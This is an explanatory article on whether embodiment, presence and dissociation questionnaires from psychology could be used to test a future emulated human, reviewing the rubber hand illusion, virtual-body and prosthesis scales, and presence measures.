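# Measuring embodiment, presence and dissociation in an emulated human

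## What would be measured in an emulated human, and why?

Whole brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build a computer model that behaves as that brain did, through the same internal processes. Nobody has emulated a human being. If someone ever does, the emulated person will need software to supply a body and a surrounding world. Whether a person could live that way and stay psychologically well is an open question, though part of it looks measurable. Psychologists already have questionnaires and laboratory tests for how far people feel that a body is theirs, that they are in the place they see, or that they are detached from their body or surroundings. These tests were built for people with biological brains, so any claim about what they would show in an emulation rests on inference from human evidence or on argument.

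### Emulation and simulation

In computing, an emulator lets one machine run another machine's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, apply the word to brains and separate it from simulation. In their usage a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. They give a stricter version in symbols. Let a system have the state *x*(*t*) at time *t*. It takes an input *I*, moves to its next state by a rule *f*, and produces an output *O* by a rule *g*:

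*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model with its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the system if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f* once each state of the model is matched to a state of the original. The outputs then agree because the internal workings match, not because someone chose *G* to make them agree.

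An emulation of a real brain probably cannot meet this definition exactly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between the emulation and the original can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, an emulation may do something different from what the original would have done, as long as the original might have done it. An emulation's score on a questionnaire therefore need not equal the original's, but it should differ by no more than the original's own scores would from one week to another.

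*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model trained on someone's diary as its example of a simulation, as distinct from an emulation. Such a model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The model could also fluently fill in a form about how its body feels, despite having no body. An emulation's answers would at least come from the processes that used to produce the person's answers.

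Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements in emulation by level. At one level is the "individual brain emulation", whose activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other. At a higher level is the "mind emulation", which has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original's. They set this level aside because its criteria are philosophical, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave consciousness out of their review. Scales for the feeling of having a body involve both levels. A score records behavior, which an individual brain emulation could reproduce, but psychologists use it to learn about experience, which belongs to the higher level.

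As of late 2026, brain emulation work has reached the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report a wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, but say that modeling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body and obtained several behaviors, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the public demonstrations that followed the male map's release and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose source code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and getting such a loop to work in an intact wiring map was still a research problem. Papers such as *Sensorimotor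 behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) have since addressed this problem.

Human-scale brain models exist, in a sense. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one that ran on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders inferred the connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimeters, which is far too coarse to capture anyone's memories. The largest piece of human brain researchers have mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimeter.

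### How much body would an emulation need?

A brain model needs something to move and something to sense with. In Sandberg and Bostrom's scheme, a body simulation translates between nerve signals and the environment and tracks the bodily states that affect the brain. They call a simulated body "adequate" if it gives the emulation enough information, of the right kind, to function and act, and "convincing" if it feels the same, or nearly the same, as the original body. They grade the simulated environment in the same way. An adequate environment provides enough input to start the brain model and let outsiders evaluate it, while a convincing one is hard or impossible for the emulated person to tell from reality.

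Missing knowledge separates the grades more than computing power does. Estimates from 2008 put a complete body at about a hundred trillion operations per second and a convincing world for all the senses at several hundred trillion, compared with at least a million trillion for a human brain modeled at the level of individual spiking neurons. Game engines could already provide sight and sound in 2008, but nobody had worked on simulated smell or taste for virtual reality. A believable meal would need a fine-grained model of the food in the mouth, and realistic touch might need updates a thousand times a second. However, people tolerate many inaccuracies. They fail to notice a 20 percent change in an object's length when their attention is elsewhere, and a change of about 3 percent when they are looking for it.

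Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to make do with the adequate grade. The only reason they give for needing a convincing environment is to keep emulated people, or other emulated mammals, mentally well over the long run. They think a person might adapt to an adequate world but would probably find it confining or understimulating. They don't extend this concern to the body, saying only that newly started emulations may need time and effort to learn to use it, but the concern seems to apply there too. "Adequate" is defined by function, so a body can qualify by letting its owner walk, speak and pick things up, and none of those abilities shows how the body feels from inside. If early emulations do get adequate bodies, testers will have to find that out separately.

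Researchers also disagree about how closely the body must follow the original, and Zanichelli and colleagues set out both positions. Those who want a close reproduction point out that brain function deteriorates in people deprived of sensation or movement. They add that practice tunes skills and reflexes, in the spinal cord as well as the brain, to the lengths, weights and muscles of a person's own limbs, so a generic body might make those skills useless. Hormones, metabolites and the rest of the body's chemistry also act on the brain all the time. A person's baseline temperament and drives may depend on their particular chemistry, so leaving it out could change the person.

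The other side holds that a working feedback loop with the environment is enough. On this view, identity depends on long-term memories and personality traits, which the brain stores, while the body mostly contributes passing states such as moods. People lose limbs and organs, or receive artificial cochleas and retinas, and remain who they were. The brain's sensory and motor areas also form maps of the body, which give engineers an orderly place to attach new inputs and outputs. The view holds only if the emulation can adapt, for instance through emulated plasticity (the changes in connections by which brains learn).

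The evidence from deprivation is weaker support for the original body than it first appears, since it shows that a brain needs some loop but gives little reason to think the limbs in it must be the original ones. The argument from skills is stronger, though a skill that practice tuned to one body might be retuned to another. On the other side, the cases of loss and replacement are all partial. An amputee keeps the rest of the body, including its blood chemistry, and no one has ever exchanged everything at once. The condition about plasticity is also hard to meet. The two reference models for which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate computing needs both omit long-term plasticity, so an emulation built like that could form no new memories and presumably could not get used to a new body. Both models also omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signaling on which the argument about temperament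 depends.

The two sides mostly argue about whether the emulation would work and whether it would be the same person. An amputee can function well with an artificial leg and remain the same person, yet still feel that the leg is a piece of equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that better body simulators will let researchers settle the dispute by experiment. Researchers would then need an outcome to compare between bodies, and if that outcome is how life in the body feels, they would have to measure embodiment, presence and dissociation.

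### Embodiment, presence and dissociation

Embodiment is the feeling of having a body, controlling it and being inside it, which psychologists call ownership, agency and self-location. Presence is the feeling of being in the place one perceives, with one part about the place and another about the events in it. Dissociation is a loosening of the normal unity of self, body, memory and surroundings. The two forms that matter most here are depersonalization and derealization.

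| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Body ownership | The feeling that a body or body part is one's own | A person glances at the hand beside the keyboard and takes it for theirs without checking |
| Agency | The feeling of causing and controlling a body's movements | Flicking a light switch and feeling "I did that" |
| Self-location | The feeling of being where the body is | Sitting at the back of a lecture hall and feeling that one is there, not up on the stage |
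| Presence: place illusion | The feeling of being in the place one perceives | Someone in a virtual reality headset steps back from a painted cliff edge on a flat carpet |
| Presence: plausibility illusion | The feeling that the events there are really happening | The same person apologizes after bumping into a virtual stranger |
| Depersonalization | Feeling detached from, or unreal in, one's own body, thoughts or feelings, while knowing that this is only a feeling | After a sleepless night, someone hears their own voice in a meeting as if another person were talking |
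| Derealization | Feeling that the surroundings are unreal, dreamlike or distant | Shortly after a car accident, a familiar street looks like a stage set |

These feelings can occur separately, though they usually occur together and few people have reason to notice that there are several of them. When a doctor taps a patient's knee and the leg kicks, the patient feels that the leg is their own but not that they kicked it, which is ownership without agency. A practiced video game player has something close to the opposite, controlling a character fluently without feeling that its body is their own. A headset that shows a scene but no body can make its wearer feel very much in the room, even though they see only floor when they look down. Someone with derealization may find the street unreal but their own hands ordinary.

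In an emulated person, the combination to watch for is probably full control of a body that does not feel like their own. They could walk, type and catch a ball exactly as the original did, and pass every test of movement, while their arms still seemed to them like well-made tools. A video game player's lack of ownership over the character's body is harmless because the player has another body. The emulated person would have no other, so the same low ownership score might be a sign of depersonalization. A tester who added control, ownership and related feelings into a single total would miss this combination.

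### What have people proposed to test?

Existing tests of brain models mostly measure neural activity and behavior. One benchmark reviewed by Zanichelli and colleagues scores models of zebrafish larvae on how well they use 10 seconds of activity in over 70,000 neurons to predict the next 30 seconds. Another proposal, the "embodied Turing test", would pass a virtual animal if it behaved indistinguishably from a real one in new surroundings, regardless of what went on inside it. A person who moved well but felt that nothing was real could pass both kinds of test.

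The broadest proposal for emulated humans comes from two researchers at the Carboncopies Foundation, an organization that promotes emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, take it as an axiom that emulation will succeed and ask how a buyer or a regulator could tell a good one from a cheap one. Every design choice, such as the length of a time step or the number of compartments in each model neuron, trades accuracy against cost, and small errors may add up. They want a large battery of tests to show what each saving does to the person. Part of it would examine the network itself, for instance its firing rates and the timing of its spikes. The rest consists of tests that psychologists already give to people:

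- mazes, mental rotation and peg boards, for spatial and manual skill
- N-back and Benton tests, for memory
- the Stroop, Wisconsin Card Sorting and Tower of London tests, for attention, flexibility and planning
- tests of language, social understanding, professional aptitude and specific personal memories.

The tests they name include no scale for embodiment, presence, depersonalization or derealization. The closest is the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which they mention, along with a scale of spiritual change, for checking whether an emulation still responds to meditation or to simulated drugs. Peg boards test how well an emulation controls its hands, but not how it experiences them.

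This omission looks unintentional. Linssen and Koene write that there is no standard test battery, that more tests may be needed, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that cheap emulations could predispose people to mental disorders or create "new classes of mental disorder not found in nature". If that danger is real, one of its likelier forms must be a lasting sense of being unreal or of inhabiting the wrong body, which the cognitive tests on their list could easily miss.

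### What makes a score worth having?

A questionnaire borrowed from human psychology is only useful if its scores are meaningful. Linssen and Koene define reliability as the extent to which a test gives consistent results regardless of the occasion, the examiner or the version of the form. One way to check it is to split the test into halves and see whether people score similarly on both. With emulations, researchers could also run variants of the same model, for example with a different time step, and compare the results.

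Validity is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A reliable test can still be invalid. If people filled in a body ownership questionnaire according to how much they enjoyed the experiment, it could give steady scores for years but measure enjoyment. Linssen and Koene ask that a valid test cover its whole subject and predict how people fare in the real world. Tests that claim to measure the same thing should also agree closely with one another.

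A test can be reliable and valid in one group and still mislead in another, and this is the problem of measurement invariance. Suppose a person's answer to question *i* depends on a hidden feeling *η*, such as depression:

answer*ᵢ* = *τᵢ* + *λᵢη* + error

Here *λᵢ* is how steeply the answer rises with the feeling, and *τᵢ* is the answer someone gives when the feeling is at zero. The same score means the same thing in two groups only if *τᵢ* and *λᵢ* are the same in both. Depression questionnaires often include questions about tiredness and poor appetite. Cancer and its treatment tend to cause both, which raises *τᵢ* for those questions in patients, so a patient and a healthy person with equal totals may not be equally depressed. An emulated person could similarly gain points for derealization by agreeing, as a plain statement of fact, that the surroundings seem artificial.

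Linssen and Koene make a similar point when they note that test norms are likely to mislead for people who are culturally distinct from the population behind the norms. An emulated person would differ from that population more than any human being has. Checking would also be difficult, because researchers normally estimate *τᵢ* and *λᵢ* from large samples of each group, and the first emulation would be a group of one. Running a thousand copies would not help much, because copies of one person do not vary as a thousand different people do.

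### Normal by which standard?

Even a trustworthy score does not settle whether the emulated person is psychologically normal, because "normal" has at least three meanings here. It can mean the same as the original person before scanning, within the range of the human population, or free of distress and impairment. The third meaning is closest to what a clinician cares about.

Linssen and Koene give an example in which the standards produce different results, though they do not use it for that purpose. They write that if the original person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too, because the tests are meant to show correspondence with the original, not to produce scores for someone to improve. An emulation that reads slowly and misspells is therefore normal compared with the original but below the usual range for the population. Whether it is impaired depends on its life, since someone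 who works by voice may hardly notice the dyslexia, while an editor may be miserable. If the emulation instead reads fluently from the start, it meets the standards for population range and freedom from impairment but fails as a copy, because something in the model differs from the scanned brain.

Emulating a person who had lived with depersonalization for years before the scan would raise the same difficulty with more at stake, because a faithful emulation would suffer too, and it would be odd to call that a success.

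Comparing the emulation with the original person has a further weakness, because it requires scores from before scanning and assumes that the model caused any later change. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift simply because someone has left a biological body, and they accept that this will confound the comparison. A higher depersonalization score in the emulation could therefore come from a defect in the software or from a sound mind reacting to what has happened to it. Whoever has to repair the model needs to know which it is, although the emulated person would need help in both cases.

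## How do questionnaires measure whether a body feels like one's own?

People rarely notice that their body feels like their own, so psychologists learn little by asking about it directly. The rubber hand illusion, a 1998 experiment, avoided this problem by making people feel that a rubber hand was their own. Almost every embodiment questionnaire derives from that experiment. Most still suit only someone who has both a real body and a false one, but an emulated person would have only one body.

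### The rubber hand illusion

Ten people took part in the original version. Each rested their left arm on a table, hidden behind a screen, and looked at a life-sized rubber hand in front of them. The experimenters used two small paintbrushes to stroke the rubber hand and the hidden hand in time with each other. After ten minutes, the participants described the experience in their own words and rated nine statements about it. They reported feeling the touch of the brush they could see, as though the rubber hand had sensation, and eight of the ten spontaneously described the rubber hand as theirs.

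A second experiment tested whether the illusion shifts where people feel their hand is. With their eyes closed, participants slid their right index finger along an edge below the table until it seemed level with the left one. After the real and rubber hands were stroked in time with each other, participants' aim had moved 23 millimeters toward the rubber hand. After strokes slightly out of time, it had moved 13 millimeters the other way, and participants reported the illusion for 7 percent of the session, compared with 42 percent when the strokes were in time. Psychologists call the shift toward the false hand proprioceptive drift, and out-of-time stroking has become the usual baseline.

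*The rubber foot illusion* contains a version of the statements for a foot. Three describe the illusion: feeling the touch where the rubber foot is touched, feeling that the visible brush causes it, and feeling that the rubber foot is one's own. The others are controls, which describe experiences that sound just as odd but do not count as the illusion, such as having an extra limb or feeling one's real limb turn rubbery. Someone who agrees with everything, or who has guessed that the experiment is about strange sensations, will probably agree with the controls too.

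A teaching protocol from JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, uses the first three statements to decide whether the illusion occurred. It also has the experimenter tell anyone who reacts during the brushing that such experiences are normal, which hints at what participants are expected to feel. According to *Prosthetic embodiment*, a systematic review, researchers conventionally treat the same three statements as the measure of ownership. Only one of them mentions ownership, and the other two are about touch.

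### From statements to scales

Longo, Schüür and colleagues (2008), in *What is embodiment?*, studied how many different feelings the illusion involves. They had five people describe it freely and drew up 27 statements from the transcripts. A group of 131 students then rated each statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree) after a minute of brushing in time and again after a minute of brushing out of time.

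Researchers look for structure in such answers with factor analysis. It extends the equation given earlier for depression scores by letting several hidden feelings contribute to each answer:

answer*ᵢ* = *τᵢ* + *λᵢ*₁*η*₁ + *λᵢ*₂*η*₂ + … + error

Researchers see only the answers, so they infer the feelings behind them from how the answers correlate. Suppose people who agree that the rubber hand belonged to them also tend to agree that it was part of their body, but are no more likely than others to say they enjoyed themselves. Then one feeling probably lies behind both answers about the hand, and a different one behind the answer about enjoyment. Factor analysis finds a small set of feelings that accounts for most of the correlations, along with each statement's loading *λ* on each feeling. Longo and colleagues used principal component analysis, a similar method that summarizes the answers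 without assuming hidden causes.

When the real and rubber hands were brushed in time, four components accounted for 55 percent of the variation in answers. Embodiment of the rubber hand was by far the largest, followed by loss of one's own hand, a sense of movement, and how pleasant or interesting the experience was. Longo and colleagues then analyzed the ten embodiment statements separately and found three components, ownership, location and agency, which are close to the three parts of embodiment that researchers use now. Average ownership and location scores were positive when the brushing was in time and negative when it was not. Agency scores were negative in both conditions, as expected when neither hand moves.

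The scores were also related to proprioceptive drift, which is measured outside the questionnaire. People with larger increases in ownership and in location showed more drift, while agency made no difference. This is decent evidence of validity, though drift also depends on a kind of report, because people judge where their finger lies.

Longo and colleagues point out that a questionnaire can identify a component of embodiment only if it includes statements about that component. They also say that the ideal experiment would compare having a body with having none, but that this belongs to philosophers' thought experiments about brains in vats, because nobody can take a person's body away. An experimenter could do this to an emulated human by switching off the body simulation. This might well be cruel, and because deprivation affects the brain, the answers might reflect the deprivation more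 than embodiment.

*The network of the subjective experience in embodiment phenomena* (Tosi and Romano, 2022) examined whether the same feelings appear when the false object is a whole body, which had been unclear. It pooled data from 118 people who had undergone a full-body illusion. Each wore a headset, looked down, and saw a mannequin's lower body in place of their own. For two minutes, a stick tapped the mannequin's leg once a second while an experimenter tapped the participant's leg in sync. Participants then rated 14 statements adapted from those of Longo and colleagues.

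Ordinary factor analysis suggested two factors, embodiment and disembodiment, but the model fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.74, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. Tosi and Romano also tried a network analysis, which links two statements if they remain correlated after allowing for all the others, removes the weak links, and looks for clusters. The result was four clusters: ownership, agency, co-location (feeling that the real and false legs are in the same place) and disembodiment. A model with those four groups had a fit index of 0.94.

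The improvement is less decisive than it looks, because Tosi and Romano checked the four groups on the same people whose answers had suggested them. When they resampled the data a thousand times, four groups appeared in 48 percent of the samples and three in 29 percent. Three of the four groups also contain only two statements each.

The disembodiment statements still matter for an emulation. They describe legs that seem fake, out of control or hard to locate, and agreement with them was unrelated to ownership of the mannequin's legs. In an earlier study of 298 people, those who felt more ownership of a rubber hand also tended to report more disembodiment. Tosi and Romano suggest that the results differ because a rubber hand lies beside the real one and has to displace it, while the mannequin occupied the same place as the participant's body. If losing one's own body is a separate experience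 and not just low ownership, testers would have to measure it as well as ownership.

### Questionnaires for virtual bodies

Once headsets could give people a whole moving body, researchers each adapted the rubber hand statements differently, often using a single question for each feeling. Roth and Latoschik (2019), in *Construction of a Validated Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire*, tried to replace these different versions with one scale. They began with 16 statements and kept 12, four for each of three factors. People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and each factor's score is the average of its four ratings.

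| Factor | Sample statements | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | "It felt like the virtual body was my body"; "The virtual body felt like a human body" | 0.78 |
| Agency | "I felt like I was causing the movements of the virtual body"; "The movements of the virtual body were in sync with my own movements" | 0.76 |
| Change in the perceived body | "I felt like the weight of my own body had changed"; "I felt like the width of my own body had changed" | 0.77 |

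Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of how well the statements in a scale agree with each other. For *k* statements with equal spread and an average correlation of *r*, it is

*α* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

An alpha of 0.78 from four ownership statements means an average correlation of about 0.47 between them, so the statements overlap a good deal but are not duplicates. Alpha depends on differences between people, which a single emulated person could not provide.

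Roth and Latoschik tested the three factors on 196 people with a confirmatory analysis, in which researchers assign statements to factors in advance and check whether that grouping reproduces the correlations in the data. The predicted correlation between two statements in the same factor is the product of their loadings. "It felt like the virtual body was my body" has a loading of 0.81, and another ownership statement, about the body belonging to the person, has a loading of 0.71, so the two should correlate at about 0.58. For statements in different factors, the product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors, which was 0.69 for ownership and agency. The first ownership statement and an agency statement with a loading of 0.80 should therefore correlate at 0.81 × 0.69 × 0.80, or about 0.45. The predictions came very close to the data, with a comparative fit index of 0.998,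 partly because the researchers dropped four problematic statements and tested again on the same people.

A further experiment tested whether the scores respond to a known fault. Twenty-two people moved their arms while their avatar followed with a delay of about 90, 207 or 353 milliseconds, or with a short delay that jumped irregularly. Ownership and agency scores were lowest at the longest delay, while change scores did not respond. A questionnaire designed for the rubber hand illusion, reworded for avatars, showed no significant effect in the same people. Sensitivity to delay is useful because a simulated body could easily lag. There is less evidence that the scores respond to appearance. Ownership was not significantly higher among 23 people who designed their own avatar than among 25 who received a standard one.

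The questionnaire has no statements about self-location. Roth and Latoschik justify this by arguing that disturbed self-location mostly occurs in disorders, and that virtual reality normally aims to put people where their avatar is. That is reasonable for a game, but someone testing an emulated person for disorders would want those statements included.

The main alternative came from a review of about 30 earlier experiments, which produced a list of 25 questions in 2018. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco, in *Avatar Embodiment. A Standardized Questionnaire*, revised it in 2021 using 443 completed questionnaires from nine experiments, only one of which had included all 25 questions. They removed those that did not apply to every experiment, such as ones about mirrors or threats, and those that correlated poorly with the rest. Sixteen remained, in four overlapping subscales: appearance, response (feeling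 affected by what happens to the virtual body), ownership and multi-sensory. Their alphas range from 0.72 to 0.82. Each subscale is the average of six or eight answers, many of which count twice, and the total is

embodiment = (appearance + response + ownership + multi-sensory) / 4

The revised total detected a difference that the original had missed. In one experiment, people who saw an avatar in place of their body averaged 3.43 out of 7, while people who saw no body averaged 2.08. In another, people aged 30 or over scored lower than younger people, but Peck and Gonzalez-Franco warn that this difference could be spurious because the older group had only nine people and the younger group had 92. They also suggest that the avatars may have looked too young.

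Two features of the scoring would cause problems with an emulated person. The statement about controlling the virtual body as if it were one's own counts toward the ownership and multi-sensory subscales. There is no separate agency subscale, though Peck and Gonzalez-Franco offer an optional two-item agency score. An emulated person who controlled their body perfectly but felt that it was not theirs would therefore get ownership points for the control. Agreeing with "I felt out of my body" also raises the embodiment score. This makes some sense for someone wearing a headset, since leaving the real body may be part of entering the virtual one, but the same answer would be a warning sign in a person with only one body.

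The revision also removed most of the control statements. Peck and Gonzalez-Franco found that statements such as those about having more than one body, or the body being someone else's, added noise and probably confused people. Roth and Latoschik also dropped their only reversed statement. As a result, anyone who agrees with every statement gets the highest score on either questionnaire, and researchers can't tell from either one how far suggestion shaped the answers.

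Researchers often use only part of a questionnaire. *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment* (2026) kept three ownership items and left out those that did not apply, such as the one about touch. It also turned the virtual hands a plain, translucent blue while participants answered, so that they would rate the hands from the experiment rather than the ones in view. An emulated person would find it hard to set their body aside in this way while answering.

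### A real room and its replica

All these scores compare one experimental condition with another, such as brushing in time and brushing out of time. None was designed to show how much ownership a person feels over their everyday body. *The sense of embodiment in Virtual Reality and its assessment methods* (2023), a review of these measures, notes that people do not usually question whether their real body is their own, except in certain illnesses. This helps explain why so few researchers have asked about it.

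In *Are Embodied Avatars Harmful to our Self-Experience?*, Döllinger, Wolf and colleagues (2023) changed "virtual body" to "visible body" in the Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire, so that participants could answer it about their real body as well as an avatar. They photographed 40 students and university staff with an array of cameras to make a lifelike avatar of each, and built a virtual copy of their laboratory. Every participant did slow movement exercises in the real room and in the copy, half of them in front of a mirror.

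| Average rating | Real room | Virtual replica |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Agency (1–7) | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| Change in the perceived body (1–7) | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Noticing what was going on inside the body (1–10) | 7.9 | 7.2 |

The real-room column is the closest these scales have to a norm. People were rating their actual bodies, yet their average scores for ownership and control were below the maximum, and they reported some change. Döllinger and colleagues suggest that a few may have been mildly depersonalized, or that the question itself makes people doubt something they normally take for granted. An emulated person with an ownership score of 6 might therefore be no worse off than anyone else. The figures come from one small group of young people who had just spent three minutes looking in a mirror, so they are not enough to set a cutoff.

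While in the replica, participants also noticed less of what was happening inside their bodies and found it harder to keep their attention on it. The more changed they felt, the less they noticed. Questionnaires given after the session showed no difference, and neither did a test in which people counted their heartbeats for 45 seconds without taking their pulse. The headset, controllers and body trackers may account for some of the distraction, since participants did not wear them in the real room.

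Their hearts and stomachs were the same in both rooms, so mainly their attention must have changed. In an emulation, low awareness of the body could also occur because the body simulation might supply weak internal signals or none. Asking the person to count their heartbeats would help distinguish these causes, since the tester could read the true count from the software. If someone who could normally sense their pulse now felt nothing, that would be a reason to inspect the signal.

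### Scales for a body one keeps

An emulated person might live in a simulated body for years, much longer than the minutes an illusion lasts. The closest human parallel may be an artificial leg. Bekrater-Bodmann (2020) developed the Prosthesis Embodiment Scale in *Perceptual correlates of successful body–prosthesis interaction in lower limb amputees*, using online answers from 118 people who had lost one leg and used a prosthesis. Factor analysis found three factors: ownership and wholeness, agency, and anatomical plausibility (the leg is in the right place and has the right form). Most users embodied their prosthesis by the scale's standard.

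*Factors Associated With Prosthesis Embodiment and Its Importance for Prosthetic Satisfaction* describes a scale with ten statements, such as "The prosthesis is part of my body". People look at their prosthesis or walk with it, then rate each statement from −3 to +3. The aim is to find out whether the leg has become part of the body or remains a tool. *The German adaptation of the Amputee Body Image Scale* uses a revised scoring from 0 to 27, based on a Rasch analysis, which checks whether the items rank people consistently on a single dimension.

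This questionnaire suits an emulation better than the illusion questionnaires in several ways. No experimenter has to induce an illusion, the statements are in the present tense, and a person can answer them again after a month or a year. The artificial leg also replaces a lost body part instead of duplicating one that is still there. Amputees remember the original leg, as an emulated person would presumably remember their original body.

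The parallel is weaker for a whole body. Someone with a prosthetic leg can compare it with their other leg and with the rest of their body, which is clearly theirs, while an emulated person could compare only with memory. The usual total score would also hide cases where someone controls the body well but has little sense that it is theirs. A tester could borrow the scale's approach and some of its statements, but its norms would mean little for a whole body.

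Regular users of social virtual reality, who meet other people as avatars, also have a lasting second body. *Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction* (2026) surveyed about 300 of them, and one item was about feeling that one's avatar is an extension of one's "real body". The measure covers habitual use instead of a single session, but it still requires the respondent to have two bodies. Of the existing scales, the one for prostheses is the better starting point.

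### Which statements could an emulated person answer?

Questionnaire statements that concern only the body the person has now can be used unchanged. Statements that are about ownership, control or location but mention a virtual body or a prosthesis need rewording. The rest describe a relation between two bodies, so they have no meaning for someone without a second, physical body.

| Statement | Origin | In an emulation |
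|---|---|---|
| "my hand was out of my control" | Longo and colleagues' list | Usable as it stands |
| "I couldn't really tell where my hand was" | Longo and colleagues' list | Usable as it stands |
| "I felt like the weight of my own body had changed" | Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire | Usable as it stands, if the instructions say since when |
| "I felt out of my body" | Avatar Embodiment Questionnaire | Usable as it stands, but agreement must lower the score |
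| "It felt like the virtual body was my body" | Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire | Reword: "This body feels like my body" |
| "I felt like I was controlling the movements of the virtual body" | Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire | Reword: "I feel that I control this body's movements" |
| "I felt as if my body was located where I saw the virtual body" | Avatar Embodiment Questionnaire | Reword: "I feel that I am where I see my body" |
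| "The prosthesis is part of my body" | Prosthesis Embodiment Scale | Reword: "These legs feel like part of my body" |
| "my hand was moving towards the rubber hand" | Longo and colleagues' list | Meaningless |
| "my (real) body were turning into an 'avatar' body" | Avatar Embodiment Questionnaire | Meaningless |
| The avatar is an extension of one's real body | Social virtual reality survey | Meaningless |

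The statements that need no change mostly describe something going wrong. In the illusion experiments, losing track of one's own hand was a side effect of accepting the false one. If there is no false hand to accept, reporting that loss would suggest a disturbance. The original control statement about having three hands could also stay, since an emulated person with two hands who agrees with it is either answering carelessly or having a problem worth knowing about.

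The Virtual Embodiment Questionnaire would suit an emulated person best, because the wording Döllinger and colleagues used already works for someone with one body. The statement about moving "in sync with my own movements" needs the most care. In a headset it compares the avatar's movements with those of the wearer's limbs, so for an emulated person it would have to be about whether the body moves when they intend it to. Far more of the Avatar Embodiment Questionnaire would not apply. Four of the eight statements in its appearance subscale describe a real body drifting toward a virtual one, turning into it, taking on its posture or following its movements. A fifth is about wearing different clothes from the ones worn to the laboratory.

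Researchers have asked people about embodying unusual body parts. In *Having Dog Ears "for Real"*, Khan, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had 28 people report their sense of embodiment toward a pair of virtual dog ears and toward the whole avatar, and found that the two tended to rise together. *SRL Proxemics* (2026) adapted an embodiment questionnaire to extra robotic arms and had ten people think aloud while answering, to find out how they understood phrases such as "looked normal". Thinking aloud gives better evidence than a correlation of what people took the questions to mean, and it would work even with a single emulated person.

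It would be especially useful for "This body feels like my body". Someone could agree simply because they have no other body, not because this one feels like theirs. People in the real room had no other body either, and their average of 6.1 instead of 7 suggests that at least some of them answered from feeling. Researchers could study this before an emulation exists by giving the reworded statements to thousands of people, including amputees and people with depersonalization, and asking about the bodies they live in every day. Until someone does, no score on these scales can be taken to show a normal sense of one's own body.

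## Can presence be measured in someone who has no other world to be in?

An emulated person might feel at home in their body and still find the world around it unconvincing. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to measure how present people feel in virtual reality. Their methods suit people who put on a headset, seem to be somewhere else, and then return to the room they started in, whereas an emulated person would have no other place to return to.

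### Two illusions and a proviso

Mel Slater, who studies virtual reality at the University of Barcelona, divided presence into place illusion and plausibility illusion in 2009. *A Separate Reality* (Slater and colleagues, 2022) traces place illusion, the sense of being in the place one sees, to the way perception changes as the body moves. When people turn their heads, the view swings the other way, and when they crouch, the underside of the table comes into sight. All their lives, this has happened only in places where they were. If a headset reproduces these changes, the simplest conclusion for the brain is that they are in the place they see. A novel or a desktop screen can't produce this illusion, because a glance to one side shows the room the person is in.

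Plausibility also depends on whether the surroundings respond to what the person does, and whether some events involve them without any prompting, as when a virtual stranger smiles at them. If the scene imitates real life, it must also match what the person knows about it, and mismatches are hard to foresee. Some participants objected to a virtual bar because soccer fans would never drink in a bar with that decoration. In another program, a whale swam between tall buildings, and people accepted it without comment.

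Slater specifies that, in both illusions, people know for certain that they are not in the place and that the events are not happening. Someone who sees a virtual cube falling knows there is no cube, but jumps back before that knowledge can stop them. This condition distinguishes presence from delusion. It also makes the definition hard to apply to an emulated person, whose sense of being in a simulated kitchen may not be an illusion.

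### What the questionnaires assume

The *OmniPres Guide and Compendium* (van Baren and IJsselsteijn, 2004) already listed 29 presence questionnaires, with between two and 103 items each. Three of them have been especially influential.

| Questionnaire | Sample content | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Witmer and Singer's Presence Questionnaire (1998) | "How much were you able to control events?"; "How natural did your interactions with the environment seem?" | Control, naturalness and involvement produce presence, so ratings of them measure it |
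| Slater, Usoh and Steed's questionnaire (1994) | Whether the virtual world became the person's reality; whether they remember it as "somewhere that you saw" or "somewhere that you visited" | People can compare being in the virtual place with being in an ordinary one |
| Igroup Presence Questionnaire (2001) | A sense of "being there"; how aware the person was of their real surroundings; how real the virtual world seemed | Presence combines location, involvement and realism, and the real room competes for attention |

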